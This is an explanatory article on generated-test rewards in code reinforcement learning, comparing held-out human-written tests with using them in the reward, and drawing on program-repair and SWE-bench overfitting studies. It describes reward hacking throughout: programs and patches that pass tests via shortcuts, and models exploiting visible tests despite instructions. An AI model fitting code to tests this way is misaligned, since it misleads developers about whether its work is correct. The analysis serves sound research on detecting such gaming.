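# Held-out human-written tests as a check on generated-test rewards in code reinforcement learning

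## How generated tests become a reward, and what a held-out human suite adds

Reinforcement learning for code trains language models to write programs. The model attempts a programming problem many times, a computer runs each attempt against the problem's set of tests, called a suite, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The simplest kind of test pairs an input with the output a correct program should return.

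Language models now write many of the test suites used in code reinforcement learning, as well as the programs, because people have written far too few tests to train on. The score on model-written tests can keep rising while the programs get no better. One check is to set aside some human-written tests, keep their results out of training, and track the gap between the scores on the two kinds of test. Researchers disagree about whether this is the best use of human-written tests, and much of the disagreement is about how a test result changes the model.

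### One round of training

The policy is the model being trained. In each round, it receives a problem, such as writing a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. The policy samples several programs, which differ because sampling involves chance. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and used 32 questions in each training step. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 attempts at each coding task. The median example here uses four programs.

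Suppose a model has written three tests: median(1,2,3)=2, median(4,5,9)=5 and median(0,7,8)=7. Each of the four programs runs against all three, and a rule turns its results into a numerical reward. Under the standard rule, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*).

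Next comes a comparison within the group. DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives each program an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Two of the four programs pass, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Program | Generated tests passed | Reward | Advantage | Human test: median(3,1,2)=2 |
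|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the numbers, returns the middle one | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1 | passes |
| Returns its second argument | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1 | fails, returns 1 |
| Returns the largest number | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1 | fails, returns 3 |
| Returns the smallest number | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1 | fails, returns 1 |

The update raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. It also limits how far one step can move the policy, by clipping large changes in probability and penalising distance from a reference copy. These limits keep training stable but do not check whether a program is correct. The policy then samples again, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek-AI ran this cycle for 10,400 steps to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1.

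The second row of the table shows the problem. Every generated test happens to list its numbers in ascending order, so the second argument is always the median, and a program that ignores the other two arguments receives the same reward as the correct program. Because the rewards are equal, the update does not favor the correct program. A human-written test with the numbers out of order exposes the fault, but that test is not used to compute the reward.

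The problem is worse when the sample contains another failing program instead of the correct one. The rewards are then 1, 0, 0 and 0, the second-argument program has an advantage of about +1.73, and all of the upward push goes to wrong code. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often this happens with three small models trained on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the first suite, a much larger second suite rejected every program that had passed. Zhang's suites reverse the usual roles, since the weak tests were MBPP's own handcrafted ones, about three per task, and a tool generated the hundred or so stronger ones, but the update is calculated the same way whoever wrote the tests.

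The model learns almost nothing from a group in which every program passes or every program fails, because all the rewards equal the mean and the advantages are zero. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem. Ye and colleagues dealt with it before training by keeping only the tasks that a strong model solved on some attempts and failed on others.

### Why models write the tests

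Programming contest setters are skilled at writing tests that break plausible but wrong solutions, but contest platforms publish their problems and keep most of the tests private. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, collected problems from 13 platforms and found that for most of them the human-written tests were proprietary and impossible to scrape. Writing new tests by hand is slow, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, judge it affordable for small evaluation sets but too costly for large training sets.

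Developers generate tests when they don have the official ones. DeepSeek-AI lacked official tests for 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, and wanted to use the problems in the data that prepared R1 for reinforcement learning. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that produced candidate tests. The team used correct submissions to remove invalid tests. From the rest, it kept those that caught flaws in incorrect submissions.

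CodeMidas builds tasks from open-source codebases instead of contests. An agent picks a working feature, deletes its core, and describes what the missing part should do. It then runs the original code on chosen inputs and turns the recorded results into tests. The pipeline also removes the project's own tests for that feature. It produced 5,545 training tasks in 23 programming languages. The generated tests are hidden from the policy during an attempt, but they are not held out, because their results are the reward the policy repeatedly learns from.

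Some evidence suggests that generated tests can work as a reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on tests from a model specially trained to write them, and its gains were comparable to those from trusted tests. However, the test-writing model had learned with the help of trusted tests, so the result does not show that a developer can do without them.

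### False passes and false fails

A suite can accept a wrong program, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. The second-argument program is a false pass. For a false fail, suppose the model adds a fourth test, median(2,2,5)=3. The median of those numbers is 2 and their average is 3, so the model may have confused the two. The correct program now fails the suite, and so does every other program in the group. One failure is enough for a reward of 0, so they all receive 0 and the round yields no update. If a wrong program had passed all four tests, training would have pushed the policy towards it and away from the correct one.

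*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) likewise describes how, in training, false passes reinforce incorrect behaviour and false fails penalise correct behaviour. Zhang adds that false passes persist because a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears, whereas random scoring errors tend to average out.

How a pipeline obtains its expected outputs affects which errors it makes. A model that writes both the input and the expected output can get the output wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any special training, wrote correct tests 72.8% of the time for MBPP but only 20.7% of the time for Codeforces problems. Another method, used by He and colleagues, runs human-written solutions on the generated inputs and keeps the outputs on which the solutions agree. In the median example, this method would have recorded 2 as the expected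 output for (2,2,5) and removed the false fail. The false pass would have remained, because running a correct solution on sorted inputs still produces only tests with sorted inputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that inputs that break the problem's rules cause both false passes and false fails.

Newer models still make both errors. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) asked coding agents to write tests for 619 real software issues, then ran those tests on tens of thousands of patches (proposed code changes) that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. The agent that was best at rejecting incorrect patches, built on GPT-5.6-sol, caught 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. On 9.21% of the issues, its suite reproduced the fault and classified every patch correctly. That criterion is strict, since each issue has about 130 patches on average,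 and the benchmark excludes issues that most agents found easy to reproduce. Even so, a suite that rejects about half of all correct patches is a poor training reward, even if it accepts few incorrect ones.

### Proxy reward, gold score and gap

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, here the result on generated tests. The gold score is the more trusted score researchers use to judge the policy, here the result on held-out human-written tests. The policy never sees these tests, and their results never enter the reward. The gap is the generated-test pass rate minus the human-test pass rate for the same programs. In the table, two of the four programs pass the generated suite and one passes the human test, so the gap is 50% − 25%, or 25 percentage points.

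If training continues until half the policy's samples sort the numbers and half return the second argument, the proxy reward reaches 100%. The gold score doubles to 50%, so the policy has improved, but the gap between the two scores has also doubled. Every sample now earns a reward of 1, so further training on this problem changes nothing. If the early samples had by chance been different, the policy could have reached the same proxy reward with a gold score near 0 or near 100%, and only the human test would distinguish these outcomes. Training past the point where a higher proxy reward brings a higher gold score is called overoptimisation, a pattern best known from research on learned reward models.

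False fails move the gap in the opposite direction. If the suite includes the mistaken test median(2,2,5)=3, none of the original four programs passes the generated tests while one still passes the human test, so the gap is −25 points. A suite with both false passes and false fails can therefore show a small gap because the two errors offset each other.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, apply a measure of the same form to coding agents outside reinforcement learning. Each of their 30 tasks has a visible suite that checks features one at a time and a held-out suite that combines them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a held-out test would require both in one query. The gap is the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of held-out tests that it passes. They took care that the held-out suite required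 nothing beyond the written specification, since otherwise a gap might only mean that the two suites have different requirements.

The gold score is only as reliable as the human tests behind it. A program that returns the average of its three arguments gives 2 for (3,1,2), so it would pass the human test in the table. Another test, such as median(0,10,2)=2, would catch it. Professional suites have the same weakness. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built on real repositories and their developers' tests. With one model writing the attacks, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix, and with a stronger model 57.8% did. Human tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark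 rejected correct solutions. A human suite is useful as a check because its mistakes are not simply copies of the generated suite's mistakes, and the model has not been trained to exploit them.

### Held-out tests and held-out problems

"Held out" can mean that a developer withholds tests for a problem the policy trains on, as with median(3,1,2)=2, or withholds the whole problem, so that the policy never trains on it.

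Held-out human-written tests for a training problem show whether a program deserved the reward it got from the generated tests. Both suites run on the same program, so any difference between their results comes from the suites and not from the difficulty of the problem. These tests cannot show whether the policy has learned anything general, because a policy that has memorised one correct median function, for example, will pass every median test.

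Holding out whole problems can show whether learning carries over to new tasks. A policy that has learned to sort, for example, should also be able to find the median of five numbers. But if the model that wrote the training tests also writes the tests for the new problem, and again uses only sorted inputs, a program that returns its third argument will pass. Ye and colleagues set aside 200 whole tasks from their own collection, and the pass rate on them rose from 35.0% to 44.7% during training. This is good evidence that learning carries over to new tasks, but weak evidence about blind spots in the test-writing pipeline, because the same pipeline produced the tests for those 200 tasks. The gains that Ye and colleagues report on five outside benchmarks are more relevant to that question.

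Zhang's experiment used both kinds of check, a second suite on the training problems and a set of held-out problems. One set of training runs took its reward from MBPP's few original tests and a matching set took it from the larger suite, with 250 training tasks in each case. The runs on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On 292 problems that neither set had trained on, scored with the larger suite, the two differed by 0.20 points. The weak tests thus gave a good deal of unearned reward but did almost no harm that the held-out problems could detect. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so the finding may not extend to long runs of large models. It does show that inflated reward and damage to the policy need separate checks.

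Some researchers would keep human-written tests out of training so that one score remains trustworthy afterwards. Others would use them in the reward, since a better reward can prevent errors that a held-out suite could only detect. A third group thinks generated and human-written tests both miss too much, and relies on other checks, such as monitoring how the policy arrived at its program.

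## The case for keeping human-written tests out of training

Passing a test is evidence that a program is correct only if a wrong program would probably have failed. Suppose 30 of 100 programs are correct, and a test suite accepts those 30 along with 7 of the 70 wrong ones. A program that passes then has a 30 in 37 chance of being correct, or about 81%. A search then revises the 63 rejected programs until they pass. Twenty become correct, and the other 43 are still wrong but pass by using some shortcut. The search has helped, but only 50 of the 100 passing programs are correct, so a program that passes now has a 50% chance of being correct. The suite's results don't show this drop, but those of a second suite that wasn't used in the revisions would.

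Generated tests used as a reward are like the first suite, because training favours whatever passes them. If a developer adds the human-written tests to the reward, training also favours whatever passes those, and no separate score remains to check the result. A developer who accepts that human-written tests would improve the reward can still hold them back for this reason.

Machine-learning researchers follow the same rule when they evaluate a model on data it did not train on. Researchers in automated program repair extended the rule to tests, and much of the evidence for it comes from their field.

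### Student programs with two test suites

A repair tool takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and looks for a patch that makes every test pass. GenProg, a well-known example, makes random edits to the program and scores each edited version by a weighted count of the tests it passes. It then recombines randomly chosen versions, favoring those with higher scores, and stops when a version passes every test or time runs out. GenProg doesn't use a language model, but its score serves the same purpose as a reward.

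Most earlier evaluations of program-repair tools had judged patches with the same tests that guided the search for them. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used a second suite instead. They collected 998 buggy C programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory course. The programs were small, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor had written one suite for each assignment from its specification, dividing the possible inputs into classes and picking one from each. The researchers made the other suite with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's code and generates inputs that exercise its different branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch. Each suite had six to ten tests.

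In the main experiment, the instructor's tests guided the repair and the KLEE tests were held out. GenProg and a second tool, TrpAutoRepair, tried to repair the 778 programs that failed at least one instructor test, making 20 attempts per program with each of four training suite sizes. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the programs. Each patch passed all the tests that had guided it, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. TrpAutoRepair had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. When a student's program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to lower its held-out score than to raise it.

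The students' own fixes had a similar weakness. An automatic grader ran each submission against the instructor's tests and reported only how many it passed, so the students never saw the tests. Programs that passed the instructor's tests still often failed KLEE tests, and the researchers found no significant difference between the students and the tools. This could happen without the students gaming the grader, because someone who stops work when the score reaches 100% leaves in any bug the tests don't cover. A reinforcement learning policy is in much the same position, since it learns from the test results without reading the tests.

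Smith and colleagues also tested whether several patches for the same bug could correct one another, by combining them into a program that returned whatever output most of the patches gave. For GenProg, the combined program was not significantly better than a single patch. Patches generated from the same tests tend to share mistakes, so agreement among them is a poor substitute for a second test suite.

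### Swapping the suites

The closest precedent for generated-test rewards is another experiment by Smith and colleagues, in which the KLEE tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests were held out. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, a later paper by Motwani, Soto and colleagues, summarizes the results: the patches passed about 50% of the held-out tests, compared with about 80% when the roles were reversed. The expected outputs in the KLEE tests came from a correct solution, so wrong outputs cannot explain the difference. The generated tests left out important cases.

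One of the assignments was to find the median of three numbers, and a patch for it shows what the generated tests missed. The student's program passed five of the six tests generated by KLEE and six of the seven written by the instructor. GenProg, guided by the KLEE tests, added a rule that often returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. Only one KLEE test, median(2,0,1)=1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median, so the patched program passed all six. But it passed only five of the instructor's tests. It returned 8 for (6,2,8) and 2 for (8,6,2), when the answer to both is 6.

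A weakness of the experiment is that swapping the suites changes both which tests guide the search and which tests evaluate the patches. The instructor's tests may have guided the search better, or they may have been harder to pass. A developer has reason to hold human-written tests out of training if they are the stricter check, but to train on them if they guide the search better. Smith and colleagues concluded that human-written tests lead to better patches, and also recommended that future evaluations withhold some tests from the repair tool.

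The two directions also involved different sets of bugs, and one set may have been easier to fix. Motwani and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of real bugs from five large Java projects. The projects' developers wrote the human tests, and a tool called EvoSuite generated the others, taking its expected outputs from the developers' corrected code. The researchers started with 68 bugs that at least one repair tool could patch using the developers' tests. For 31 of them, the buggy program passed the generated suite unchanged. If such a suite were used as a training reward, a program with the bug still in it would earn the maximum reward.

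On the remaining 37 bugs, GenProg's patches passed an average of 94.9% of the held-out tests when guided by the developers' tests and 65.3% when guided by the generated tests. TrpAutoRepair's figures were 96.8% and 65.2%. The difference remained large and statistically significant among bugs that a tool had patched with both kinds of tests (12 for GenProg and 13 for TrpAutoRepair). A third tool, Par, gave the opposite result, but on only two bugs.

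These averages make the patches from developers' tests look better than they were. In the study's wider set of bugs, the buggy programs already passed 98.3% of the generated tests before any repair, so a patch that passes 95% may have made its program worse. That also suggests the generated tests were easier to pass than the developers' tests. GenProg's patches passed every held-out test 17.8% of the time when developers' tests guided the repair and 8.2% of the time when generated tests did. Developers' tests still produced better results on this stricter measure, but most patches in both groups failed it.

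The size of the advantage depends on how the tool searches. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) returned to the student programs with tools that use the tests to work out what value a faulty expression should have, then build a new expression to match. With one of these tools, Angelix, the source of the tests hardly mattered. 75% of its patches failed at least one held-out test when the instructor's tests guided it, and 72.7% did when KLEE's did. For two variants that built the expression differently, the failure rate was about 80% with the instructor's tests and about 95% with KLEE's. Angelix stays as close as it can to the original code, while the variants ignore it, and the researchers suggest this is one reason Angelix did better. A tool with a sensible starting point may depend less on good tests, which could favour language models,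 since they start with extensive knowledge of how people write code. Still, most patches failed a held-out test whichever suite guided the repair.

### Language models and real software issues

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, applied the method to language models. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each asking for a fix to a reported problem in a Python project. For each task, one existing system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the report. Both systems used the same language model, so one misreading of the report could affect both the patch and its test. The researchers checked the patches against hidden tests, which included the test suite written by the project's developers and older tests of features that the patch should leave alone.

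With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed their generated test failed the hidden tests (21.8%). With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%.

The researchers then let the model revise its work on the 220 tasks where Claude's patch had failed the generated test. In each round the model could change the patch, the test or both, and the system kept a change if it improved this score:

score = ⅓ (test fails on the old code) + ⅓ (test passes on the new code) + ⅓ (share of changed lines that the test runs)

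After up to 15 rounds, 22 more patches passed their generated test, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Including these 22 patches raised the overall failure rate to 25.5% (64 of 251). For GPT-4o, the rate rose to 35.9%.

In one task, the web framework Django was displaying stored JSON data in Python's format instead of JSON's. The generated test checked only one valid value. The revised patch converted valid values correctly and showed an empty field for anything it could not convert. The developers' test also checks that Django displays an invalid JSON value as ordinary text, so the patch fails.

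The failure rate among the 22 revised patches was 63.6%, nearly three times the rate among patches that passed at the first attempt. Part of the difference must come from the tasks, since the model revised its work only when its first patch and test disagreed, and those tasks were probably harder. The rest fits the argument from independence, which holds that a pass is weaker evidence once the model has searched for a way to get it.

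Revision still produced a small net gain. Eight of the 22 patches passed the hidden tests, but one of those eight tasks had already been solved, and revision broke two other correct patches, leaving a net gain of five solved tasks out of 449. Generated tests can therefore improve programs on average even as passing them becomes a less reliable sign of correctness. The small gain may be worth having for a developer who only wants better programs, but without the hidden tests, that developer would have counted 22 new successes instead of five.

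Hiding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem. When Ahmed and colleagues withheld the test's code and reported only whether the patch had passed, 13 of 18 newly passing patches failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld extra details about the failure, 8 of 14 failed. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the students' experience that a score alone is enough to fit a program to the tests behind it. *Inference Scaling FLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a related problem when a system draws new programs until one passes.

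In a final experiment, the researchers gave the model the developers' tests to work from. Of 223 Claude patches that passed these tests, only 13, or 5.8%, failed the older tests of existing features. The 5.8% and 21.8% figures measure different things, so the lower one is not strong evidence for using human tests as a guide. Once the model was working from the developers' tests, only the older tests were left to check its patches, and those mostly do not cover the new behaviour. A patch that handled only the developers' examples of that behaviour could have passed both suites.

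Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are now old models. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) provides more recent evidence from 112 past bugs in open-source projects, most of them security flaws. One check ran the patched program on an input known to crash the original, and another ran the test the developers had added with their own fix. Under good conditions the models' patches often stopped the crash, but their pass rates on the developers' test were low, and newer models' rates were only marginally higher.

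A patch can stop a crash and still fail the developers' test. For example, PHP's range function crashed when it received a number and an empty list. A patch that rejects every mixture of types stops the crash, but it also rejects a number paired with a numeric string, which PHP is supposed to accept. The crash check uses a single known input and is much narrower than a good generated suite, so the shortfall on the developers' test can't be used to estimate the gap between generated and human-written tests in training.

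### What carries over to training

None of these studies changed a model's weights. GenProg edits one program, and Ahmed and colleagues used language models without further training. Reinforcement learning changes the policy that writes every later program, so these results may not transfer to it.

The reasoning about evidence does transfer from program repair to reinforcement learning, even though one produces a patch and the other a new set of weights. Both generate programs, score them with tests and favour the high scorers. In both, a false pass counts as a success, and rerunning the same tests won't reveal the error.

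The effect may differ in size between program repair and reinforcement learning. A repair tool can try thousands of edits against a handful of tests and needs only one that passes, whereas a policy trains on thousands of problems, each with its own suite. A shortcut that works against only one suite earns no reward on other problems, so training should mainly reinforce shortcuts that work against many suites, such as assuming that inputs are always in ascending order. These are also the most damaging, because the policy can carry them into new problems, while a bad patch affects only one program. Le, Shi and Xing similarly argue, but did not test, that each false pass in training data teaches a model to write more superficial patches.

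There is less direct evidence from training. *Dr. Boot* (2025), a thesis on training language models to write and repair programs, reports that models with full access to the example tests in each problem learned to fit those examples. The author saw this by inspecting the models' output on validation problems, and removed the example tests from the main training method. Zhang's experiment with small models, described earlier, is better controlled. The weaker test suite inflated the reward but did almost no detectable harm on new problems. Zhang needed independent tests to learn that the harm was small, so such tests can be reassuring.

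Held-out tests stay independent during training only if the policy never sees them, and telling it to ignore them is not enough. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compared prompts with and without test cases. Models did better with the tests, even when the prompt told them not to use them. When the prompt showed only some of the test cases, models passed 175 to 193 tests, out of 854, that they had failed with the problem description alone. These counts do not subtract the tests they newly failed.

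The held-out tests must also differ from the training tests. In the data for *Dr. Boot*, 89 of 1,951 problems had a hidden test identical to an example in the problem statement, and many others had equivalent tests in a different format. A program that fits only the examples passes such hidden tests, so the gap between training and held-out scores shrinks even if the program fails on other inputs.

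Even without training on a held-out suite, a developer can weaken it by using its score to make decisions. The effect is small if the decisions are few. Choosing the best of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information about the tests, since log₂ 16 = 4. Using the tests as a reward conveys far more, because a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's involves grading about 5.3 million answers.

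Held-out human-written tests are independent of the training reward, but they can still miss bugs. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified failed new tests designed to break them. If the held-out tests are correct, a low score is therefore stronger evidence of faulty code than a high score is of correct code.

The argument from independence also doesn't settle how many human-written tests to reserve. A developer with human tests for 1,000 problems could use the tests for 800 in the reward and keep the other 200 problems out of training. The score on those 200 would still be independent evidence about the policy, but the developer would have no held-out tests to check whether a particular program for one of the other 800 deserved its reward.

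## The case for spending human-written tests on a better reward

A held-out test can reveal that a policy has learned a shortcut, but it does not discourage the shortcut. In the median example, a developer who keeps median(3,1,2)=2 for measurement will see a gap between the scores on the generated tests and on the held-out test. If that test is part of the reward instead, the program that returns its second argument earns 0, only the correct program gains probability, and this particular gap does not appear.

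One argument against holding out human-written tests is that it wastes them, because they can also help train the model that writes the generated tests. A human-written test such as median(3,1,2)=2, used directly in the reward, corrects programs for only one problem. If the same test helps teach the model that sorted inputs are too easy, it can improve the generated tests for thousands of other problems, including those that have no human-written tests.

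### How trusted tests train a test writer

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained their test writer with CURE, a method in which one model learns to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Every program then runs against all the generated tests and the problem's ground-truth tests, the trusted tests supplied with the dataset.

The reward for a program is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. Generated tests play no part in it. The reward for a generated test depends on which programs are correct, and CURE counts a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests:

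- If every correct program passes the generated test, its reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the generated test, its reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for coding tasks and also rewrites training problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.

The rule comes from a calculation of how far one generated test, on average, puts a correct program ahead of an incorrect one:

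μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

Here p_u is the probability that the generated test is correct, p₀₁ is the probability that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and p₀₀ is the probability that an incorrect program passes a mistaken test. The calculation assumes that correct programs always fail mistaken tests. If μ is positive and the tests are independent, the probability that a correct program passes more of m tests than an incorrect one is at least about 1 − exp(−μ²m/8). This bound reaches about 96% with 100 tests when μ = 0.5, but takes 400 tests to reach the same level when μ = 0.25.

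The guarantee does not help when all the tests miss the same bug. If the test writer only produces sorted inputs, the second-argument program passes every correct test, so p₀₁ is 1 for that program and μ cannot be positive. More tests with sorted inputs will not expose the bug.

### Why a reward for correctness produces trivial tests

A simpler rule would give a generated test a reward of 1 if every correct program passes it, and 0 otherwise. This discourages mistaken tests, but it gives median(5,5,5)=5 the same reward as median(9,4,5)=5. Almost any program passes the first test, including one that just returns its first argument. The second test catches more faults, but the model has to work out the answer and may get it wrong. For a demanding input to a contest problem, that can take a long calculation. Since the harder test earns no extra reward, training favours inputs with easy answers.

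Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured this tension in *ATGEN*, which trains a model to write a test that exposes the fault in a given program. One version rewarded a correct expected output and a fault-exposing input separately. Its inputs could expose the fault 62.6% of the time, but only 44.7% of its tests had the correct output. Another version rewarded only tests that had both. The share with correct outputs rose to 67.7%, while the share with inputs that could expose the fault fell to 47.5%. In both versions, about 30% of the tests were correct and exposed the fault.

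Wang, Yang and colleagues compared the simpler rule with CURE's over 100 training steps. Under the simpler rule, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of mistaken ones. CURE's rule lowered these figures to 36.5% and 9.1%, so incorrect programs still passed more than a third of correct tests.

Xu and colleagues train the model in two stages. At first, a test earns a reward if its expected output matches that of a reference solution and it is not copied from the problem statement. Once about 75% of tests meet this standard, a test must also make a particular wrong program fail. When they imposed both requirements from the start, the model earned almost no reward for many steps and so had little to learn from.

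### Rewarding a test for information

CURE's rule works best when at least one program in the group passes every ground-truth test. Early in training, or on a hard problem, there may be none. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, deal with this by giving programs partial credit. Their method, CoVer, gives each program a score:

y = ground-truth tests passed ÷ total ground-truth tests

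This score is the program's reward. CoVer also uses it to judge the generated tests, by measuring how much information a test's results carry about y. The measure is called mutual information:

I = Σ P(e,v) ln[P(e,v) ÷ (P(e)P(v))]

In this formula, e is a pass or a fail, v is a possible value of the score y, and each P is the share of programs with that result, that score, or both. A test that every program passes carries no information, so it earns 0. CoVer also requires a positive covariance between e and y, so a test earns 0 unless programs that pass it tend to have higher scores than programs that fail it.

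The table below applies the three rules to four programs. The ground-truth tests are median(3,1,2)=2 and median(0,10,2)=2. The program that sorts passes both, the one that averages passes only the first, and the other two fail both.

| Generated test | Sorts (y = 1) | Averages (y = ½) | Returns second (y = 0) | Returns largest (y = 0) | Simple rule | CURE | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
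| median(1,2,3)=2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| median(5,5,5)=5 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| median(2,2,5)=3 (mistaken) | fail | pass | fail | fail | 0 | −1 | 0.56 |
| median(9,4,5)=5 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 | 3 | 0.56 |

For median(1,2,3)=2, each program contributes one term to the mutual information:

¼ ln(4/3) + ¼ ln(4/3) + ¼ ln(2/3) + ¼ ln 2 ≈ 0.22

GRPO then compares the four tests with one another, as it does with programs. The test with three fives has an advantage of +0.58 under the simple rule, so training makes tests like it more common. Under CURE's rule, its advantage is −0.51, so training makes such tests less common.

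The third row shows a weakness in CoVer's formula, which rewards the mistaken test as much as the best one. Only the averaging program passes the mistaken test, and that program's score of ½ is above the group's mean of 0.375, so the covariance is positive. Mutual information measures how closely passes and scores are linked, not whether the best programs pass. If a second correct program replaced the one that returns the largest number, the mean would rise to 0.625 and the mistaken test would earn no reward. The weakness therefore matters most when correct programs are rare, which is also when partial credit is most useful.

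CoVer also removes redundant tests. It generates 32 tests per problem and keeps 16, favoring tests that differ in their inputs and in which programs pass them. On a problem about a Fibonacci-like sequence, two tests checked the third and fourth terms of the same sequence. The same two of 16 programs failed both, so CoVer kept only one of the tests. When Nunez and Najafirad trained a model with all 32 tests instead, its average score on five benchmarks was 1.7 points lower.

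### How much the programs improve

CURE provides the best evidence that trusted tests can help on problems other than their own. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on about 4,500 programming contest problems from CodeContests. The share of their 14-billion-parameter model's tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3% on Codeforces problems outside the training set, and from 72.8% to 91.6% on MBPP. The share of its programs that were correct rose much less, from 7.3% to 12.1% on Codeforces and from 76.3% to 78.5% on MBPP.

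CoVer's experiments help separate the effect of rewarding programs with trusted tests from the effect of also using those tests to train the model to write its own. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% on the five benchmarks. Using the ground-truth tests only to reward programs raised the average to 33.5%, and also training the model to write tests raised it to 35.9%. More than half of the gain came from using trusted tests directly in the reward. The remaining gain is less certain, because a repeat of the full method reached 35.3% and some of the method's advantage may come from extra computation. It used 72 GPU-hours, compared with 46 for training on programs alone.

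Nunez and Najafirad also replaced the information reward with a simpler reward for tests that programs pass. The average fell to 33.9%, only 0.4 points above the model that never learned to write tests. A poorly designed reward for the test writer can remove most of the benefit of training it.

In RLAnything, too, large improvements in the tests brought small improvements in the programs. With a fixed test writer, training raised the policy's score on the LiveBench coding tasks from 31.3% to 38.8%. Training the test writer as well increased the share of correct tests from 27.8% to 73.3%, but raised the policy's score only to 40.0%. On LiveCodeBench, training the test writer added 0.3 points. Rewriting the training problems to suit the policy's ability brought the scores to 43.2% on LiveBench and 34.1% on LiveCodeBench.

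In the main CURE and CoVer experiments, as in Xu and colleagues' work, programs earn rewards only from ground-truth tests, so training never pushes the policy to exploit the generated ones. These experiments show that learning to write tests can make a model better at programming, but not that the generated tests remain reliable when used as the reward. Wang, Yang and colleagues' separate 150-step run, described earlier, did use generated tests as the reward, as did the two studies discussed next.

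### Building stronger tests from human solutions

He and colleagues use human-written solutions in place of human-written tests. Their pipeline, HARDTESTGEN, prompts GPT-4o for ten small inputs and for programs that generate larger ones. Some of these programs produce random inputs within the problem's limits. Others produce inputs that lead to a particular kind of answer, so that the answer to a yes-or-no problem isn't "no" in nearly every test. To target likely mistakes, GPT-4o also describes several flawed solutions, such as a slow brute-force search, and writes programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail or run out of time.

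HardTests is a dataset of generated tests for about 26,600 problems. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions per problem, two of which must agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Generating the tests costs about $0.23 per problem.

He et al. compared the tests with official verdicts on 1,253 problems. For AtCoder problems they ran the contest's released tests, and for Codeforces problems they submitted programs to the site. They measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. False passes lower precision, and false fails lower recall. The table gives results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. TACO is another collection of contest problems with tests.

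| Test suite | Precision | Recall | Precision on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

Inputs aimed at likely mistakes raised HardTests' precision substantially, from 64.7% without them. Even with them, 44% of the programs it accepted on the hardest problems were wrong. Precision also depends on who wrote the programs, because stronger programmers write fewer wrong programs for the tests to accept. HardTests' precision was 93.2% on GPT-4o's programs. On programs written by people, it was 79.1%, slightly below TACO's 81.5%, although HardTests accepted many more of the correct programs.

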